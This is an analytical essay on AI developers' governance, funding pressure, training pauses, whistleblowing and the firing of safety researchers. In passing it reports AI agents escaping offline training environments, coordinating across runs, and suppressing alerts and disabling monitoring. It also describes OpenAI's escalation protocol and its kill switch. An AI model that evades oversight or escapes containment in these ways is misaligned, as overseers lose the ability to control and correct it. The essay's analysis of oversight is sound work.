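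### The board that removed Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board formally controlled OpenAI, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no seat on it. On November 17, the board dismissed CEO Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

After OpenAI's board removed Altman, investors pressed it to take him back. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and then to anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was now in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

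The evidence is mixed on whether this was a safety warning that funders suppressed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. These accounts can be reconciled, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them.

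OpenAI's board wasn't acting on evidence of a specific danger when it dismissed Sam Altman, and there is no sign that Microsoft was trying to hide one. The directors handled the dismissal badly and gave staff almost no explanation. Three days later, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter calling on the board to resign. Many employees who cared about safety could have signed because of how the directors handled it, without thinking about their shares.

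Still, the episode is strong evidence about dependence. Microsoft's money, compute and offer of employment turned out to matter more than the board's decision rights. The staff probably mattered most. Skilled researchers are very powerful suppliers in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense because they are vital, scarce and free to quit. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave credible by giving them a place to continue the work with enough compute.

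A smaller case comes closer to a funder bypassing a safety process. In 2024, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that some tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. A partner with its own copy of a model can skip the review even if the developer's rules require it.

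Neither case involves a funder telling a developer to ignore a warning, and no such case is well documented. Investors would be unlikely to put such a request in writing, so the lack of documentation is only weak evidence that they don't make them. Executives can also guess what a funder wants without being told.

Anthropic's structure would make it difficult for a funder or compute supplier to give it a direct order. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz notes that Google and Amazon receive non-voting shares, but also that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The filing caps Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose current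 members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

These rules protect Anthropic from investors who want to outvote it. OpenAI had similar rules in 2023, but they did not protect it from people who could leave and take their resources with them.

### Thirteen years of revenue

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its listing documents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17 billion and that the company had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. At that rate, or $68 billion a year, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover those commitments, even if it spent nothing on anything else.

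The comparison sounds worse than it is because revenue had grown by 47% since the previous quarter. If that rate continued for a year, the same commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. At a more ordinary 10% a quarter, they would equal nine years' worth. Growth had already slowed from 144% one quarter earlier, and Anthropic expects the rate to keep falling.

The payments are also spread over many years, with Anthropic's minimum payments to Google running to 2033 and those to Amazon to 2036. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, and Anthropic had nearly twice that in cash and short-term investments before its listing raised about $100 billion more. Some agreements depend on how much capacity the supplier delivers, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI deals after initial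 periods that end in early 2027, and excluding those deals reduces the 13 years to about 11. But the total omits another $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on Google's chips, because the amount isn't fixed yet.

Such contracts add to the cost of a pause. In an invented example, two weeks of training are worth $500 million to a developer and use $200 million of compute. If the developer rents machines by the day, it can return them during a pause, so the pause costs it $300 million. If it has to pay for the machines anyway, the pause costs $500 million. Suppose the training might cause $10 billion of harm, all of which the developer would bear. Under the earlier stopping rule, it should pause when the chance of harm exceeds 3% with daily rental, or 5% with a fixed contract.

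That assumes the machines sit idle. If the developer can use them for other work worth $150 million, the cost falls to $350 million and the threshold to 3.5%. This is realistic because compute has been scarce. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan in September to preserve capacity. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter because demand exceeded its supply. A company in that position can use many of its training machines to serve customers.

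Anthropic can afford to stop for a month but not to slow down for long, because it needs its revenue to grow. If its $895 billion in commitments fell due evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, well above its current annual revenue of $68 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice.

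Different warnings call for pauses of different lengths. Staff can repair a leaky test environment in days or weeks. If a developer discovers that nobody knows how to control the next generation of models, it might need to pause for a year or more. The contracts add little to the cost of a pause that lasts a few weeks, but a great deal if it lasts a year.

Anthropic itself has linked safety to revenue. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company had warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. This shows that it will accept delays for security, but the model is the company's most valuable property, so this is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept as much delay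 to protect people outside the company.

### OpenAI pauses anyway

OpenAI had less room for a costly pause than Anthropic, but it paused twice. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first worrying results from Astra, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. OpenAI said the tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Where the new monitoring system applied, it also increased the compute needed to run models by an estimated 20%.

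The timing was bad for OpenAI's finances. Yicai noted reports from the same week that investors were disappointed with the company's revenue, which had grown 18% in the second quarter, while Anthropic was growing much faster. If funders decided what OpenAI acted on, this would have been a natural time to press ahead.

The second pause came in late September, when OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that one of the company's agents had reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI also had its own agents attack the connections it had kept after the Hugging Face breach, and they found weaknesses in almost every one. By late October, the company had resumed training with the internet cut off. Security work like this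 can reveal unknown dangers, and the stopping rule doesn't account for that benefit.

Two qualifications apply. Altman said in August that a new model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases, so OpenAI gave up future revenue more than current sales. Outsiders also can't check the reason for a pause. Yicai quoted some commenters who suspected that "safety" could become a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the September pause, which followed a specific incident, or with the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that OpenAI could have sold.

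Dependence on funders and compute suppliers evidently doesn't prevent a pause of a few weeks, even at a company that is losing money and has impatient shareholders. Whether it would prevent a long pause is untested. Altman seems to think that depends on rivals. He said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. By September he was talking to staff about a voluntary pause alongside other developers.

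Some investors also want caution. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether a developer can grow at all (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). The same article reports that Altman had signalled OpenAI would not go ahead with its own listing amid mounting safety risks. A company controlled by its investors would not turn down the largest available source of new money, although slow revenue growth would also have made it a poor time to sell shares.

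On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and release. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that a stronger financial position strengthened the company's resolve. This is plausible, since a developer with over $200 billion in hand depends less on the next investor. But listing also gives Anthropic a public share price, which could fall when it announces a delay.

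### Competition as a stated reason

Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment on risk when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. This is the best evidence that outside pressure changes what a developer will do about a warning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. A finding that would have required Anthropic to stop under the old policy might now lead only to a published report. OpenAI had already added its clause about less careful rivals in 2025.

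The pressure on Anthropic came from competitors and not, as far as anyone has reported, from funders. Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025, shortly before the rewrite, to about $314 billion by the following autumn. Most of these commitments therefore came after the decision and can't explain it, though executives may have expected to need them.

Developers that have already ordered compute find it harder to slow down, because they need rapid growth to pay for it. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is part of staying at the frontier and drives its revenue, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. In September, the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The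 release was consistent with the essay, since he was asking the whole industry to slow down, but a company with these commitments would find it hard to do so before its competitors.

### Which dangers get a budget

Pfeffer and Salancik also argued that organisations know their surroundings only through the information they collect, and that this information tends to reflect what already matters to the people in charge. If so, funders could influence a developer long before it receives any warning, because staff and machines go to the work that funders and customers value.

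OpenAI once tried to protect some of its compute from this. In July 2023 it promised a new team called Superalignment 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, would study how to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, as both were leaving the company, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its work elsewhere.

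The promise was vaguer than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and the team was to receive 20 in total over the four years, an average of five a year. If the company's supply then grew to 300 units a year, the team's share would be less than 2%, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise. Fortune's sources evidently thought OpenAI had broken it, but the company never published figures that would settle the matter.

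Nobody has reported that Microsoft or any other investor wanted the team to have less compute. The simpler explanation is that compute was scarce, and that product teams and researchers training new models took priority because their work would bring in customers. The team's compute would then still have depended on the developer's need for customers, even if no funder intervened.

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, a kind of figure developers rarely publish. The figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic chose the week, and because safety research may need less compute than training does, since reading transcripts takes much less than training a frontier model. A series of such figures would be more useful because it would show whether the share rises after a bad incident and falls before a launch.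 In its filing, Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says it has to divide limited funds between safety, compute and expensive staff.

Sometimes a developer would lose revenue by acting on a signal it already has. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7–2.3 billion of $33.2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It continues to earn money from these customers while it investigates them, so it earns more if the investigation is slow. But its dependence on revenue didn't stop it from detecting the misuse. It looked for these customers, estimated how much they contributed, and told investors that better enforcement could reduce its revenue.

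Anthropic relies on outside funding, yet it had the highest SaferAI score, above Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division, which have rich parent companies. If outside funding narrowed the range of dangers developers plan for, Anthropic should have scored lower than those two. But Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried about safety, which probably explains more of the difference than who pays for the compute.

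## Can staff carry a warning past their managers?

An employee may see a danger that the company has neither listed as a risk nor budgeted for, and a manager may not want to hear about it. The employee can then go to someone more senior, tell an outsider, resign or drop the matter. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work, but it can also keep them quiet.

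Hirschman worried that when a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality tend to be the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively. A safety team can lose its most watchful members in the same way. In an invented example, a team has three members who would each independently notice a given problem 10% of the time and two who would each notice it 50% of the time. The chance that somebody notices is about 82% (1 − 0.9³ × 0.5²). It falls to about 27% if the two more watchful members resign in protest, but only to about 78% if two of the others leave instead.

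A resignation may be worth that loss if it makes the public aware of a serious danger. But an employee can resign only once, and won't be there to see the next problem.

A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone doesn't escape that danger by resigning either. Hirschman argued that people in this position may find it harder to leave as things get worse, because they become more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst. He was thinking partly of American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could easily discount them.

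### OpenAI's departures in 2024

According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI by mid-May 2024, including Sutskever and Leike of the Superalignment team. Five months earlier, the team's announcement of research grants had credited ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff. Only three of them were still at the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported OpenAI's leaders' reply that it was fine if meeting their safety standard delayed releases.

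OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up his equity to stay free to speak. Such an agreement removes the main benefit of leaving, because the company loses the employee but outsiders learn nothing. After the news site Vox described the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It also stopped asking for the promise and released most former employees from it.

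Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on remaining staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

That April, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers with ties to the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI had really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

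In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two with ties to Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers for protection from retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and the freedom to go public if those routes failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them came from activity that was still legal.

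OpenAI has continued to lose safety teams along with their leaders. The Next Web reported that the AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned, and that OpenAI dissolved the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed on as "chief futurist" and said its research was wrapping up, according to Tech Brew (2026). Some of this may be ordinary reorganisation, and members can continue the work elsewhere in the company, but employees who used to bring doubts to these teams had to find someone else to tell.

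### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that research.

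The number of signatures grew from 1,171 in an early version to nearly 1,400. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. If she was right, those developers employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people.

Many of the letter's signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. So the letter didn't really carry a warning past managers, because many of the managers had signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of being able to slow development, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for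 a slowdown*).

Signing was also easier because signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. Mowshowitz praises this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because it let people sign even if they thought it was too early to act. The signatories' comments show how much their views differed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive.

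The letter describes no test result or incident that a board could investigate. Its main value is probably that it creates common knowledge, which is the reason John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, gave for signing. An engineer who privately worries about the pace of research now knows that hundreds of colleagues do too, including some who run the company. That should make the subject easier to raise, but it may not make it much easier to tell one of those executives that next month's launch is unsafe.

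### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

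Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only the last four months at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Someone who had worked there for many years might have given up less by resigning, because employees keep vested shares. Coxon still owned OpenAI equity, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness was unlikely to raise its value. His financial interests make it more likely that he meant what he wrote, but they have no bearing on whether he was right.

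Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was afraid that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners or skip oversight steps. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon didn't call the safety work at either company fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. Coxon gave an informed opinion about where the industry was going and revealed no hidden incident, although headlines called him a whistleblower.

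According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, outsiders who rely on official statements will underestimate how worried insiders are.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger knows the research from the inside and still works at Anthropic, so his reply is in some ways better evidence than the resignation. It also counts in Anthropic's favour that a senior employee felt able to publish it. But a company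 can more easily tolerate a statement about the next decade than an objection to its next model. Hubinger's colleagues, like Hirschman's officials, may also already know what he thinks and have stopped reacting to it.

Politicians responded quickly, with Senator Bernie Sanders promising a bill to pause AI development. Coxon's effect inside the companies is less clear. Amodei and Sam Altman endorsed pacing after the resignation, but Amodei had already signed the July letter and Altman had said something similar in an interview that same day.

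Coxon's departure probably reduced Anthropic's ability to notice problems only slightly, because evaluating models doesn't seem to have been his main job. OpenAI lost more of that ability when David Robinson, who had overseen its safety reports, left a month later.

### Three researchers who stayed

On October 1, OpenAI fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all raised safety concerns while working there. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on catching bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to the three, Wang had coined the term "pacing".

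The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, some employees at AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of their reasoning down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI, and Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

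On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers and some others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

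OpenAI says it fired the three researchers because they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company's research leaders said in a statement quoted by The Indian Express (2026) that they had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They added that OpenAI encourages critical debate and forgives honest mistakes, and that they had championed the three researchers' voices. A spokeswoman told the Journal that staff weren't authorised to use Signal for this, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings.

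Companies like OpenAI have good reasons, including safety, to protect their model designs. Pachocki worried that the report about Astra could start an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff much the same access as its own employees, but it tells those employees not to discuss model architectures with METR staff.

The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He had used Signal as well as OpenAI's internal Slack, and said disappearing messages were a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety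 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't a problem, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

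OpenAI has not published its findings, the specific rules or the information involved. On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach.

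The researchers' outspokenness is weak evidence of retaliation. An investigation into leaks to an outside safety researcher will mostly turn up people who talk to outside safety researchers, and they tend to be outspoken about safety. OpenAI would probably have ended up with similar suspects whether its motive was secrecy or revenge. The company's stated support for the researchers' recommendations is equally weak evidence against retaliation because, as Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI would have expressed that support whether or not it meant it.

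The motive could also have been mixed. Balesni said that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Investigators under pressure to find a leaker could have treated ordinary informality as a sign of guilt, and executives might have believed them more readily about colleagues who caused trouble. The motive is harder to determine because the disappearing messages may have contained evidence that would have helped either side.

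Earlier disputes at OpenAI followed a similar course. In early 2026, the company fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. It said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Several cases are more suspicious than one, but they can occur without retaliation. A company that fires 1% of its staff for misconduct each year and employs 300 outspoken critics would fire about three of those critics a year even if it never retaliated. A better test is whether employees who broke the same rules but hadn't criticised the company kept their jobs.

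The firings can discourage warnings even if OpenAI was right. Employees who don't know which message or meeting got a colleague fired will avoid anything similar. Korbak said the three had heard from former colleagues who were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing anyone's personnel file by writing down which outsiders staff may contact, about what, and through which apps. The researchers asked for clear rules of this kind in their letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees.

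### Who may tell whom

American employers can generally fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an employee with a warning needs to know which disclosures the law protects. The main rules and one proposal are roughly as follows.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the statute | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate |
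| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any job | A suspected breach of law | Public authorities, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate |
| US securities rules | Anyone with relevant information | Possible breaches of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| EU whistleblower directive, as extended by the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in some cases |
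| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The company, federal authorities or Congress |

SB 53 does the most to help a warning get past a manager. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and proves that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Placing that burden on the company helps employees because the company holds most of the records.

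But the law covers few people and few kinds of danger. A product engineer who discovers a catastrophic flaw may not count as a covered employee. The OpenAI reviewers who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker were worried about a shooting, which would normally fall far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 might protect the concerns that the three fired researchers raised inside OpenAI, if those concerns were specific enough and involved a catastrophic risk. It doesn't list outside researchers or nonprofits among the people an employee may tell. Federal trade-secret law similarly protects someone who confidentially tells an official or a lawyer about a suspected breach of law, but that doesn't extend to a safety organisation such as METR. This leaves a practical gap. An employee who isn't sure whether a new model design is dangerous might most want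 to ask an outside expert, and the law instead points to a government office that may not have one. (California's attorney general, who can receive reports under SB 53, sued OpenAI in November and accused it of putting growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.)

European law is broader and can protect people who go to the press if they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The EU's code for general-purpose AI also treats annual reminders about whistleblower policies, and an absence of retaliation, as signs of a healthy risk culture. It is much less clear how far either helps a researcher employed in San Francisco, where the leading American developers do much of their work.

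The securities rules also restrict what companies can put in contracts. In July 2024, whistleblowers said they had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, Press Herald (2024) reported. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, a group of senators then asked whether OpenAI followed the no-retaliation policy it required of its suppliers. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year.

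Companies can promise more than the law requires, as Anthropic does with its anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Publishing such promises lets outsiders hold a company to them, but staff also have to believe them. Public evidence on whether employees know about and trust these channels is mostly anecdotal, with many of the anecdotes coming from former employees. An anonymous survey could ask employees whether they know how to reach the board, would do so, and have seen anyone suffer for it. Developers could also publish how many reports they receive and how many they uphold. A rise in reports could mean that staff are more willing to speak up, since the hospital units with the most open supervisors also reported the most errors.

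### Reading dissent and silence

If frontier developers employ about 15,000 people, as Wang's guess implies, and only one in a thousand finds the danger intolerable, there could still be 15 public resignations. A handful of resignations is therefore weak evidence of what a typical employee thinks. People who resign over safety were probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with, and some can afford to leave more easily than others.

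Employees' silence is hard to interpret because people who stay quiet for different reasons look the same from outside. Many have thought about the risks and sincerely believe that their company handles them better than its rivals would. Others don't think much about the risks because they see their work as just a job. Some are waiting for shares to vest, need the employer's support for a visa, or have seen what happened to a colleague who spoke up.

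A single warning is more useful when outsiders can check it. Coxon gave up a lot to speak, but nobody can yet confirm his forecast about the whole industry. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face breach are anonymous and may have given up nothing, but they named a specific weakness in monitoring that OpenAI later admitted.

The same approach would help with dismissals. OpenAI may have lawful and even convincing reasons that it can't publish because they involve other employees' privacy or the design of a model. Somebody independent could read the file on outsiders' behalf. The board's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the three researchers wrote to, could compare the investigators' evidence with how OpenAI treated other people who used Signal for work, and announce whether it agreed with the decision.

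## Do new escalation rules, outside assessors and reporting laws repair the channel?

A board committee can review a dismissal, or almost any other warning, only if someone gives it the whole file. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) see this as the main thing to fix. They write that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose its own investigators, decided what those investigators saw, and will decide what to do about their findings, even though it has personal, institutional and financial interests in the outcome. On this view, nobody should rely on a company to hear bad news about itself, and new internal rules will fail for the same reasons as the old ones.

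But outsiders would have been too slow on June 27. The staff on call had to decide about a test that was already running, and an outside expert would have needed days to understand the logs. A developer therefore needs internal rules that work within minutes, and outsiders who can check over months whether staff follow them.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

In its August technical report, OpenAI announced a protocol for misaligned behaviour. The protocol will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, such as agents trying to get around a boundary, coordinating across separate runs without permission, or getting past another company's security. It will also set out how severe each behaviour is, which teams must join the response, and who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify an outside victim and approve a restart.

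The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof, since in June the test kept running unless somebody had a good reason to stop it.

The rule still depends on what staff count as a false positive. The June responders had traced their alert to a hacking test and could sincerely have called it a false positive. The list of behaviours matters more here than the time limit, because agents in that test were also coordinating through a message board, and that coordination should now require escalation whatever the explanation for the port sweep.

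When OpenAI replayed the July breach through its wider monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The September escape, which led to an 11-day halt in training, is better evidence because OpenAI had already expanded the monitoring. A model in training got online through a fault in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

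Still, a model reaching the internet from a network that should be offline is about as clear as a warning gets. Many alerts will be vaguer, and they could wear staff out. In an invented example, monitors page staff 40 times a week and only one alert is real. If staff can rule out four in five of the false alerts within half an hour, they still pause about eight harmless jobs a week (39 × 0.2). Researchers who keep losing work will complain, and the easiest way to placate them is to declare alerts false more readily.

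Agents can also interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to a lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI can now stop a research job quickly once someone decides to. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that gives each job an identification number. Every time a job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. Output for that job ends within 35 seconds of a stop order, and if Control Room fails, every job loses access to the models.

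This is sound engineering because it doesn't rely on each research team to write its own off switch. But Control Room shortens only the part of a response that comes after the decision to stop, and the responders on July 19 probably spent most of their time working out what was happening. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop. Those figures would help outsiders tell whether staff are using the new rules or working around them.

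### Safety cases, a new director and internal audit

OpenAI now also requires every research job that runs agents to have an approved safety case, in which researchers explain in advance why the job is safe. In November, OpenAI said a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

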